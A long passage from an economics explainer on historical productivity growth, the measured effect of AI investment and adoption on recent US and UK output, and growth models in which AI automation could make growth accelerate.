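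Most of the early difference came from catch-up growth. In 1950 the ten largest Western European economies produced half as much per hour as the United States, which had adopted decades of inventions while Europe fought two wars. They reached 81% of the American level by 1972 and 106% by 1995. Catch-up growth can be very fast, because copying a factory takes less time than inventing one, but it slows as the backlog of inventions left to copy shrinks. Japan also had a large backlog. The Banque de France (2015) finds that the productivity wave from electricity, the combustion engine and industrial chemistry reached Japan, Britain and the euro area only after the Second World War.

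The rapid growth of postwar Europe and Japan is therefore poor evidence of how fast new technology can raise output. The relevant comparison for AI is growth at the frontier, where firms have nobody ahead of them to copy, and it slowed too. Gordon and Sayed found that American growth was 1.67 percentage points lower in 2005–15 than in 1950–72. European growth was 1.68 points lower in 2005–15 than in 1972–95, when Europe had reached a stage similar to America's in 1950–72. Largely the same industries were responsible for both falls, which suggests a common technological cause more than bad policy in one country.

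Europe did not match the American revival in productivity growth of 1995–2005. Output per hour in electrical machinery, which includes computer and telecommunications equipment, grew by 17.6% a year in the United States and 4.8% in Europe. European output per hour had fallen to 90% of the American level by 2005 and 86% by 2015.

### Why steady growth is a puzzle

Over a longer period American growth looks steady. Output per head grew by 2.03% a year between 1870 and 2007, a period that included electric light, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. This was not guaranteed. Each generation has had to find larger improvements than the one before to keep growth at the same rate. Growth of 2% adds $320 a year to an average income of $16,000, but $1,280 to an average income of $64,000.

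It has done so by putting many more people to work on them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the average pay of highly skilled workers. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by that number. If research productivity were constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. The paper tests this on the whole American economy and on technologies whose progress is easy to measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip and crop yields.

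| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy (TFP) | 1930s to 2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |

Computer chips are the clearest example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year for over four decades, in line with Moore's law, the observation that it doubles about every two years. Sustaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Other ways of adding up the industry's research spending give factors between 8 and 26. Counting Intel's research alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in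 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

Research effort is harder to count in other fields. The crop figures, for example, cover only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pesticides and other crop protection, the declines in research productivity shrank, and productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year. Some growth theorists had also argued that research productivity could be constant for each product, with the extra researchers spread over more products. The case studies are evidence against this, and so are company accounts, which show that research productivity fell at more than 85% of firms.

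Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that none of this is surprising. After 25 doublings a chip holds about 32 million times as many transistors as at the start, and the next doubling must add another 32 million times the original number, so *Must-Read* sees no reason to expect it to take the same number of people as the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, since they count an idea as a percentage improvement and say that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Whether larger absolute gains are also getting harder to achieve depends on a number in the next formula.

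### Growth in researchers, and a world without it

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, describes the creation of ideas with one equation. Leaving out a constant, and assuming that researchers do not duplicate one another's work, it is

growth rate of A = R / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth forever. If β is positive, A^β rises as technology improves, so a fixed number produces less and less growth. Growth stays constant only if R rises as fast as A^β does, which means

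growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

and therefore

long-run growth rate of A = growth rate of R / β

The number of researchers working on chips grew by 6.8% a year, and the number of transistors per chip grew by 35% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 0.2. Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the whole American economy.

The objection about chips is right for Moore's law but not for the economy as a whole. Multiplying the first equation by A gives the amount that technology gains each year, R × A^(1−β). With β at 0.2, the value for chips, one researcher adds more transistors as chips improve, but with β at 3, the value for the economy, one researcher adds less to productivity as it rises, even in absolute terms. This fits Philippon's finding that American TFP has risen by equal yearly steps since the 1930s, because keeping the steps equal took a far larger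 research effort.

The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, since they would eventually be the whole population. In the long run R therefore grows at the rate of population, *n*, and

long-run growth of income per head = γ × *n*

where γ combines 1/β with the effect of better technology on output. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, estimate γ by dividing 1.61% annual growth in ideas by 4.2% growth in researchers, which gives 0.38. Jones's later paper uses one-third. So if population grows by 1% a year, income per head can grow by only about 0.3% a year in the long run.

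American income per head has grown about 2% a year since 1950. Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points of that to longer schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.3 to better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, 0.7 to a growing share of people doing research, and 0.3 to population growth. The first four sources cannot rise indefinitely. Years of schooling, for example, rose from about 4 in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century and have since levelled off. On this account, the steady 2% came mostly from temporary gains that happened to overlap, so growth could slow considerably even if nothing goes wrong. The split between research and population growth is rough because it depends on a parameter, γ, whose value Jones assumed.

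As in the fuller version of Kremer's model, growth eventually stops if population stops growing, but it would slow gradually. With a constant number of researchers, β at 3 and technology initially improving by 1% a year, the equation implies annual growth of 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after a century. Technology would by then be 1.6 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times if growth had stayed at 1%. If the number of researchers instead shrank by 1% a year, technology would never exceed 1.6 times its starting level. Jones, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, has warned that growth models assume a constant or growing population and that this may not hold in future.

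More researchers could postpone the decline. Technology crosses borders, so researchers anywhere can contribute to growth in the richest countries, and China and India still have many talented people who have never had the chance to do research. AI might also add researchers, as Alexander noted.

### Electricity and computers

A major new technology should appear as a break in the growth trend, and electricity and computing are the best-documented candidates. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat) dates the productivity wave to the years between the world wars in the United States and to the period after 1945 in other countries. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the layout of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric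 motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power. The larger gains came once every machine had its own motor and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, a change that took about a generation.

Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Gains of that size leave output per hour about 10% to 35% higher than it would otherwise have been, but growth later subsided each time.

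Computing followed a similar path, but its wave of growth was smaller and shorter. Growth in output per hour was 1.6 percentage points higher in 1997–2005 than in 1981–97, with TFP contributing 1.0 point of the increase and capital deepening 0.6. The Cato Institute's *Understanding growth slowdown* reports that industries making information technology, with 2.5% of total output, produced the bulk of TFP growth after the early 1970s. An industry of that size whose productivity grows by 17.6% a year adds about 0.44 points to national growth. Industries that invested heavily in computers accounted for most of the rest, while others had little or no revival.

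Economists still disagree about why the revival in productivity growth ended. The financial crisis of 2008 probably made the slowdown worse, since firms that are short of money cut research and put off buying new equipment. But growth in output per hour had already dropped from 2.2% in 2005 to 1.1% in 2006. American firms also moved much of their computer manufacturing abroad, which took a very productive industry out of the national figures. Neither cause explains the whole slowdown. Gordon and Sayed found that industries with little computing slowed sharply after 2005, although their growth had not revived earlier. *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) contrasts two explanations, the shock of the crisis and a slowdown in trend growth that many countries shared. The timing of the slowdown and its spread across industries favour the second.

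### Solow's paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for about two decades while productivity growth slowed, a puzzle that became known as the Solow paradox. Crafts's estimates somewhat weaken the paradox. Crafts estimates that computers and telecommunications equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points of annual growth in 1974–90, roughly half of the growth in output per hour, while other sources of growth had weakened.

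*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers another explanation, which is that statisticians undercount investment. A firm that buys computers must also retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and reorganise its departments. These are investments because they raise output in later years, but national accounts record most of them as running costs.

Suppose that 100 employees produce 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the business around a new technology, so it makes 90 units. Statisticians record a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the redesign, which is worth another 10 units. The next year everyone returns to production and output is 103. If one of the extra units is an ordinary 10% return on the ten units invested, productivity has really risen by 2%, but statisticians attribute all 3% to productivity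 because they never recorded the investment. Measured productivity is therefore 10 units too low in the first year and one unit too high in the second, so a plot of the error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

The error in the growth rate is largest when a new technology is spreading quickly. It disappears once firms invest in reorganisation at a steady rate, because the unmeasured output and the unmeasured input then offset each other.

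Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. When a firm's market value rises by more than it has spent on recorded equipment, they attribute the excess to intangible investment that goes with the equipment. Monopoly profits or investors' enthusiasm can also raise share prices, so the method may overestimate this investment. Their corrected level of American TFP is 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, and most of the gap comes from software.

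The J-curve helps explain why new technologies take so long to show up in the statistics, but it explains little of the slowdown after 2005. Correcting for it adds about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth between 2004 and 2017, but official TFP growth had fallen by 1.3 points. Even if the correction had added nothing to growth in the earlier years, it would account for less than a quarter of the fall, and in fact most of the gap between corrected and official TFP opened before 2005. Inklaar and Ruzic also find that slower TFP growth remains the immediate cause of the slowdown after allowing for intangible assets.

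Syverson applies the argument to AI, pointing out that measured growth can understate a technology's effect for well over a decade, so slow growth while firms are adopting AI would not show that AI has no effect. But a disappointing technology would also produce slow growth, and output figures alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### How economists apply the record to AI

Software and automation have spread through the economy for decades without making it grow faster. The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is not 100 million times as productive.

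Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, concludes that we would be lucky if AI matched even the short revival in productivity growth of the 1990s. Robert Gordon has long argued that the most valuable inventions came early and that later ones matter less, which would make the revival an exception. But the delays with electricity and computing suggest that twenty or thirty slow years at the start are weak evidence about how large a technology's effect will eventually be.

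Another possible explanation, from Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that the great inventions of the past 150 years kept growth from slowing. Without computers, growth might have fallen well below 2%, and AI could be the next invention that keeps growth near 2%. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much American growth has depended on automation. They divide production into tasks that people or machines can do, and estimate that in the tasks machines have taken over, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. They also estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, 87% of American total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

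Automation may have supplied most of the growth while leaving its rate unchanged. One explanation is that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below one. Even when machines make some tasks almost free, total output still depends on the tasks that people do, and those improve slowly. Growth then continues only if machines take over more and more tasks.

The 87% is a rough figure because it depends on which tasks firms had automated in each year. No statistical agency records that, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research it and call this their "heroic measurement". The assumption about substitution has better support, because it fits the hundred-million-fold fall in the cost of computing alongside 2% growth. It also means that the record since 1945, when people still did a large share of the work, is good evidence about partial automation but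 much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can do nearly every task.

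## How much has AI added to growth so far?

AI affects today's growth figures in two ways, which headlines often mix up. Building data centres raises spending immediately, whether or not the AI they run proves useful. Using AI can raise output per hour, as steam and computers eventually did. Only the use of AI could bring a lasting rise in the growth rate, because construction adds to growth only while spending on it is still rising.

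### What the data-centre boom has added

American companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) calculates that by the third quarter of 2026 this spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. But he estimates that it has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports.

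Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and then removing the part that went on foreign goods:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million. It pays American builders $25 million and buys $75 million of servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by $25 million, which is what Americans produced. The servers have no net effect on GDP because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports.

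Furman assumes the same proportions for the whole boom. Imports account for about 90% of the computers and 80% of the communications equipment, but only 10% of the construction. Subtracting imports leaves a quarter of the 1.3%, or about 0.3%, as the direct addition. He thinks the true import share could be higher, and at 85% the direct addition would be only 0.2%.

He estimated the indirect effects with FRB/US, the 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. People who earn money from the boom spend some of it, which raises GDP further. The Fed responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other borrowing. So far these effects roughly cancel, so the total stays near 0.3%.

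The rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the total to about 0.6%, because people with more wealth spend more. A rough check of this wealth effect gives a similar figure. Bivens's *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* uses a common estimate that households spend about 2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock-market wealth. Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition* reports that American households' net worth rose by $13 trillion in the year to early 2026, mostly through shares. Two per cent of that is $260 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. Furman attributes about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since the launch of ChatGPT to seven companies tied to the buildout, and two-fifths of 0.8% is about 0.3%. The periods do not match, so the agreement is only approximate.

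The boom began in mid-2024, so an extra 0.6% of GDP amounts to roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year, in an economy growing by 2% to 2.5%. Other estimates are much larger. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in Mint, attributes nearly a quarter of recent growth to AI investment and about a third to AI investment and share prices together. Furman himself calculated in 2025 that, without data centres and information technology, growth in the first half of that year would have been only 0.1% at an annual rate (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*).

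Removing a category of spending from GDP, as in that 2025 calculation, exaggerates its importance, because much of the equipment was imported and some of the money and workers would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks the boom caused part of this fall, because businesses in several regions cannot find construction workers, though he notes that deportations have also reduced the number of workers. If competition for builders and credit caused even half of the fall, it would cancel out the 0.3% that the buildout adds directly.

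The accounting is different for gross world product, because one country's imports are another's exports. The United States bought about $90 billion of computer equipment, chips and other electronics from Taiwan in the first five months of 2026, compared with $20 billion in the same months of 2024, and that production counts in Taiwan's GDP. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so spending worth 1.3% of American GDP is about 0.3% of gross world product, assuming it displaced nothing else.

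The boom may have much further to go. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032, averaging 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that is more than the country spent on canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications in their booms. But even this much spending would directly add little to growth. If spending rose from its old trend of about 1.2% of GDP to 3.6%, and three-quarters of the increase went abroad, the direct gain would be 0.6% of GDP, spread over several years. Once spending levelled off, its contribution to growth would end. If the buildout stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, Furman's model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

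### Output per hour since 2023

Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity gain from AI. He believes a small gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Output per hour in American business outside farming, the official measure that newspapers usually quote, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% is probably too low, because it was published on 5 November, before the government raised its estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3% on 25 November, as RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports.

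Quarterly figures swing widely, so longer averages are more useful. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) suggests that the current trend will rival the revival of 1997 to 2005 if it continues. However, 2.2% is also the average since 1947, according to newmoney's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek article on the same figures. Productivity growth has so far returned to its postwar norm after an unusually weak decade.

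The figures also change after publication. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025. Estimated output did not change, so average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%.

In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, examined the sources of the pickup using a slightly broader measure that includes farming. On that measure, output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% a year in 2005–2022. More capital per worker and more intensive use of capital and labour contributed 1.3 percentage points of the recent growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5 but below the 2 points it contributed during the revival of 1996–2004.

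Most of the pickup came from investment and from firms using existing resources more intensively. Only about 0.2 percentage points came from the part of growth that economists associate with better technology, an amount no larger than the March revision to the official average. Some of the extra capital is AI equipment, so AI also contributed through investment.

### Allowing for how hard firms are working

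Ordinary TFP rises whenever output grows faster than recorded inputs, and statisticians do not record every input. Suppose a factory with 50 workers and ten machines gets a rush of orders. The workers speed up, the machines run longer, and output rises by 3%. Statisticians record almost the same workforce and the same machines, so measured TFP rises even though the technology has not changed, and it falls again when the rush ends.

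The San Francisco Fed removes this effect with a method developed by Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball. Nobody measures effort or the running time of machines across the whole economy, so the method infers them from average hours per worker. A firm that needs more output quickly tends to lengthen the working day, push its staff harder and run its machines longer, all at the same time. Changes in hours per worker, which surveys do record, therefore reveal changes in the other two. The result is an estimate of utilization, and

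utilization-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − utilization growth

The table gives annual rates in percent from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August. The last row averages the four quarters.

| Quarter | Output per hour | TFP | Utilization | Adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.55 | 3.52 | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33 | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
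| 2026, first | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.32 | −2.13 |
| 2026, second | 1.20 | −0.34 | 1.85 | −2.19 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

Rising utilization accounts for three-quarters of the year's growth in output per hour. Capital and skills account for slightly more than the remaining quarter, so adjusted TFP fell. In May 2026 Carl Benedikt Frey contrasted a headline rate of 1.8% for late 2025 with 0.2% after adjustment. The latest headline rate is 3.6%, for the third quarter of 2026, and the latest adjusted rate is −2.2%, for the second quarter.

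Neither of the latest figures deserves much weight alone. Firms' know-how does not shrink by 2% a year, so the adjusted series must contain a good deal of noise. The Fed leaves several of the method's corrections out of the quarterly version because the data are too limited. The August update also came before the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of second-quarter growth in output per hour from 1.4% to 2.1%. Li's average of 0.7% over more than three years is a better guide to the trend. Firms' unrecorded spending on reorganisation, the J-curve effect, may also be holding measured TFP down.

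The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) tried to separate trend from noise with a statistical model. The model assumes that the economy switches between regimes of fast and slow productivity growth, each usually lasting for years. It estimated the probability that the economy was in the fast regime at the end of 2025 as 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on adjusted TFP.

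The economists then repeated the exercise with data ending in 1997, after the computer revival had begun. Both probabilities were rising, and the one based on output per hour was higher, but neither was conclusive. The model therefore could not have confirmed a real revival in its first two years. A mixed result now is compatible with another revival, but a temporary investment boom would also produce a mixed result. Adjusted TFP has fallen in both quarters published since, so the 21% estimate would probably be lower today.

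### Britain with the same tools

British firms can buy the same AI models as American firms, but Britain has had no data-centre boom on the American scale, so it offers a partial comparison. News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) reports that British output per hour in July to September 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year before, as output rose 2.0% and hours worked fell 0.5%.

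One good year of British productivity growth has made up for poor ones, leaving growth since 2019 slightly below its long-run average. Output per hour was 8.8% above its 2019 average, or about 1.2% a year, compared with an average of 1.3% for 1997 to 2024.

The British figures are also new, because the Office for National Statistics has just changed how it counts hours and workers. That change alone raised estimated growth in output per hour between 1997 and 2024 from 34.0% to 40.7%. The first estimate for the latest quarter relied partly on substitute data, and the Office advises users to look at long-term trends. A gain from AI of one or two tenths of a percentage point a year would not be detectable in these figures, since the choice of method changes average annual growth by about as much.

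### From faster tasks to a larger total

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Releasing software also involves deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and dealing with users. If writing code makes up a share *s* of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then

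releases are multiplied by 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

With *s* at 0.36, releases rise by 30%, and even AI that wrote code instantly would raise them by only 56%. The calculation may overstate the coding gain, because programmers with AI can produce more code than they need or split the same work into more pieces.

More software releases do not necessarily raise the value of output by the same proportion, because users have limited time and a new application may take them from an old one. If an industry produces 2% of national output, a 30% rise in its output would add a one-time 0.6% to the total. The gain could be larger if better software later raises productivity in other industries.

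A similar loss can happen inside offices. Suppose an employee spends ten hours of a forty-hour week drafting documents, and AI halves that time. She can now do in 35 hours what took 40, so her output per hour rises by about 14% if she fills the five free hours with equally useful work, or if she goes home early and her employer records 35 hours. If she stays at her desk and works more slowly, her output per hour doesn't rise, though her job has become easier. Experiments that time people on single tasks measure the hours saved but not how workers use them.

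Li checked whether the industries that use AI most have begun to raise national productivity growth. According to Census Bureau surveys, adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. She compared each industry's contribution to growth in output per hour in 2024–2025 with its contribution in 2006–2019. Professional services' contribution rose more than any other industry's, but the contributions of information, finance and education did not rise.

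This is weak evidence against the idea that AI is already driving the national pickup, because two years is a short period and statisticians struggle to measure the output of banks and schools. Professional services may well be an early case of a real gain, but Li's comparison cannot show whether AI caused it.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP records market transactions, so it misses much of the benefit of a free chatbot. Someone who uses one to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200 is better off, but GDP is $200 lower. But if a firm produces more because its workers use a free chatbot, GDP includes the extra output.

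We can roughly estimate the value of free AI services that GDP leaves out. Furman's figures imply an American GDP of about $34 trillion, and the country has roughly 270 million adults. If every adult valued free AI services at $20 a month, the total would be $65 billion a year, or 0.2% of GDP. For the missing value to reach 1% of GDP, the average adult would have to value them at about $100 a month. That is plausible for enthusiasts but high for an average that includes people who never use AI. If the whole 1% had appeared over three years, true growth would have been about 0.3 percentage points a year higher than the official figure.

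AI's free benefits would have to be far larger to account for a real acceleration missing from measured GDP. If an extra two percentage points of growth a year had gone unmeasured for three years, those benefits would need to be worth about 6% of GDP, or $7,500 a year for each adult.

GDP also missed some of the value of earlier inventions, from free television to web search. Growth figures have become less accurate only if the missing value is growing faster than before. That could be happening with AI, but adding all of its unrecorded value to recent growth would skew the comparison with earlier decades.

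Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. If a subscription costs the same as last year but the model behind it is much better, statisticians should record a fall in the quality-adjusted price and a rise in real output, but they have no agreed unit for the quality of a chatbot. Growth is understated by roughly the share of AI services in final spending times the quality improvement that statisticians miss. If households spent 0.3% of GDP on AI subscriptions and statisticians missed a 50% improvement, growth would be understated by 0.15 percentage points. Firms' subscriptions matter less because the benefit should appear in what those firms sell.

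Errors in equipment prices have a less obvious effect. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. If part of that increase reflected better chips, the country received more real equipment than the statistics show. For imported machines, the error affects investment and imports by similar amounts, so GDP barely changes. But the country would have more capital than the statistics show, so some of the growth credited to TFP would belong to capital. Correcting the error would reduce AI's measured effect on efficiency.

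### How large an effect could be hiding in the figures

If AI caused the whole rise in American output per hour above its earlier trend, it has added one percentage point a year since 2023, raising output per hour by a little over 3% in total. If it caused only the rise in total factor productivity, it has added about 0.2 points a year, or 0.7% in total. The official figures are consistent with either estimate and with no effect at all, since a strong economy and ordinary investment could explain the pickup, and one quarter's revision can move the averages by a few tenths of a point.

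An effect of several points a year is very hard to reconcile with the growth figures. Other sources of growth would have to have collapsed at the same time, or free services would have to be worth thousands of dollars a year to the average adult. It is quite possible that smaller effects of this kind have hidden part of AI's contribution. If growth would otherwise have slowed, as Charles Jones's accounts of American growth suggest it eventually must, AI may have contributed more than the rise above trend.

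Even the one-point rise is at least as large as the acceleration in British output per head after 1822. The US rise between 1996 and 2004 was larger, but it faded. The British acceleration was a growth break because it lasted for generations, and the present pickup is less than four years old.

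## Could automation by AI make growth feed on itself?

Even if AI caused the whole recent pickup in productivity growth, it has added only about one percentage point. Some economists think growth of 20% or 30% a year is possible. Their argument rests on two feedback loops that scarce human labour now holds back. In the capital loop, AI systems and robots do the work, and the income from that work buys more of them. In the research loop, AI systems make discoveries that make the next AI systems better, cheaper or more numerous.

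Davidson sees both as ways to restore a feedback that ended in the late nineteenth century, when higher output stopped leading to more people. An AI workforce can grow whenever output grows, because firms can buy more of it.

### The capital loop

Robert Solow's growth model, from the 1950s, shows why the capital loop does not run today. Output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

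Here α is capital's share of income, roughly a third. Each year the economy turns a fraction *s* of its output into new capital, and a fraction δ of the old capital wears out, so

growth rate of K = *s* × Y/K − δ

Doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26%, so output per machine falls by 37%. Saving therefore adds less and less to growth, until it only replaces machines that wear out. After that, output per person grows only if technology improves.

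In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones interpret α as the share of tasks that machines can do. If technology improves at rate *g*, output per head grows in the long run at *g*/(1−α), because better technology also raises output, some of which is invested in more machines. In the table, *g* is 1.2% a year.

| Share of tasks that machines do (α) | Output after doubling the machines | Long-run growth of output per head |
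|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.26 times | 1.8% |
| 1/2 | 1.41 times | 2.4% |
| 3/4 | 1.68 times | 4.8% |
| 9/10 | 1.87 times | 12% |

The table's predictions are too large to fit the past. Machines took over one task after another in the twentieth century, yet growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly steady. Aghion and colleagues match this record better by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a constant rate and capital's share at about a third, although people end up doing almost none of the tasks. The steady record therefore doesn't rule out a very different future if machines ever take over the last tasks.

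In that case α equals one and labour drops out of the equation. Output is simply A × K, where A is now output per unit of capital, and

growth rate = *s* × A − δ

Extra machines no longer run short of workers, so the growth rate does not fall as they accumulate. With a saving rate of 30% and depreciation of 5% a year, the formula gives:

| Output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
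|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5% | 14 years |
| 1/2 | 10% | 7 years |
| 1 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1.17 | 30% | 2.6 years |

The American economy produced about 0.4 units of output per unit of capital in 2023, with GDP of roughly $27 trillion and a capital stock of about $70 trillion. If full automation left this ratio unchanged, growth would not be explosive. If the ratio fell to 0.33 and people saved only 20% of output, growth would be 1.7%, no faster than today. The speed of the feedback depends on how much a dollar's worth of machines can produce when they also do the work of people.

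Technology might also keep improving after full automation. If A starts at a third and rises by 1% a year, total output grows by about 6% a year at first and 16% a year seventy years later. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as on Roodman's curve.

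### What an artificial worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated how productive such machines might be. They treated AI workers as something the economy can buy, like other capital, gave labour a weight of 0.7 in production and held technology constant. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an artificial worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

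At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is $15,000. They then estimated the actual cost. A common guess is that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and at 2023 prices the hardware to match it cost about $15,000, the same as the limit. In the terms of the previous table, a unit of capital would yield about 1.5 units of output a year, so saving 20% of output would make capital grow by 30% a year. Their calculation ignores depreciation, but they note that if the machines wore out at 30% a year, a saving rate of 40% would keep growth at 30%, and some East Asian countries have reached that saving rate.

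The least certain number in the calculation is the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an artificial worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate that would cut them by 90% in a little over eight years. But the estimate also leaves out the cost of a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial spot-welding robot costs about $100,000, and an artificial worker that cost that much would require a saving rate of 75%. Growth above 30% is therefore much easier to imagine in an economy of office work than in one that also needs physical work, such as building houses and caring for the old.

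A 2023 estimate held that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace the limit would now be several billion, more than the world's human workforce, so a shortage of chips is a weaker objection than it was to the idea that AI could make growth feed on itself. But nobody yet has software that could use those chips to do every job.

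Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that if the population does not grow, extra output has to make each person richer, and that producing ten times as much of the same goods would not make everyone ten times as well off. They answer that raising average incomes to those of the wealthiest residents would multiply most countries' GDP many times over without any new technology.

Growth at these rates also requires continued saving, much of which comes out of wages that automation may shrink. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when saving from the income of machines and AI alone can pay for continued automation, a point they call breakaway. Before breakaway, fast automation can undermine itself by reducing the workers' savings that help to finance it. In their model, accumulating AI workers always raises saving from non-wage income, and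 shifting income towards the owners of AI can bring breakaway closer even when the latest automation lowers output. The model gives no date or probability for breakaway, but it does show that the saving rate, *s* in the growth formula, can vary. If owners saved 15% instead of 30%, and each unit of capital produced one unit of output, growth would be 10% instead of 25%.

### Growth before the last task

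Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated the transition to full automation, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The computing needed for the most demanding task that machines can do rises exponentially over time, in line with Moore's law.

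In the business-as-usual case in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), people always have harder tasks left to do, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the AGI cases, human tasks have a maximum difficulty, which machines reach within 20 years in one case and within five in the other. Growth then rises about tenfold, to a little under 20% a year. At the saving and depreciation rates used above, that requires annual output of about 0.8 per unit of capital. Wages collapse as full automation approaches.

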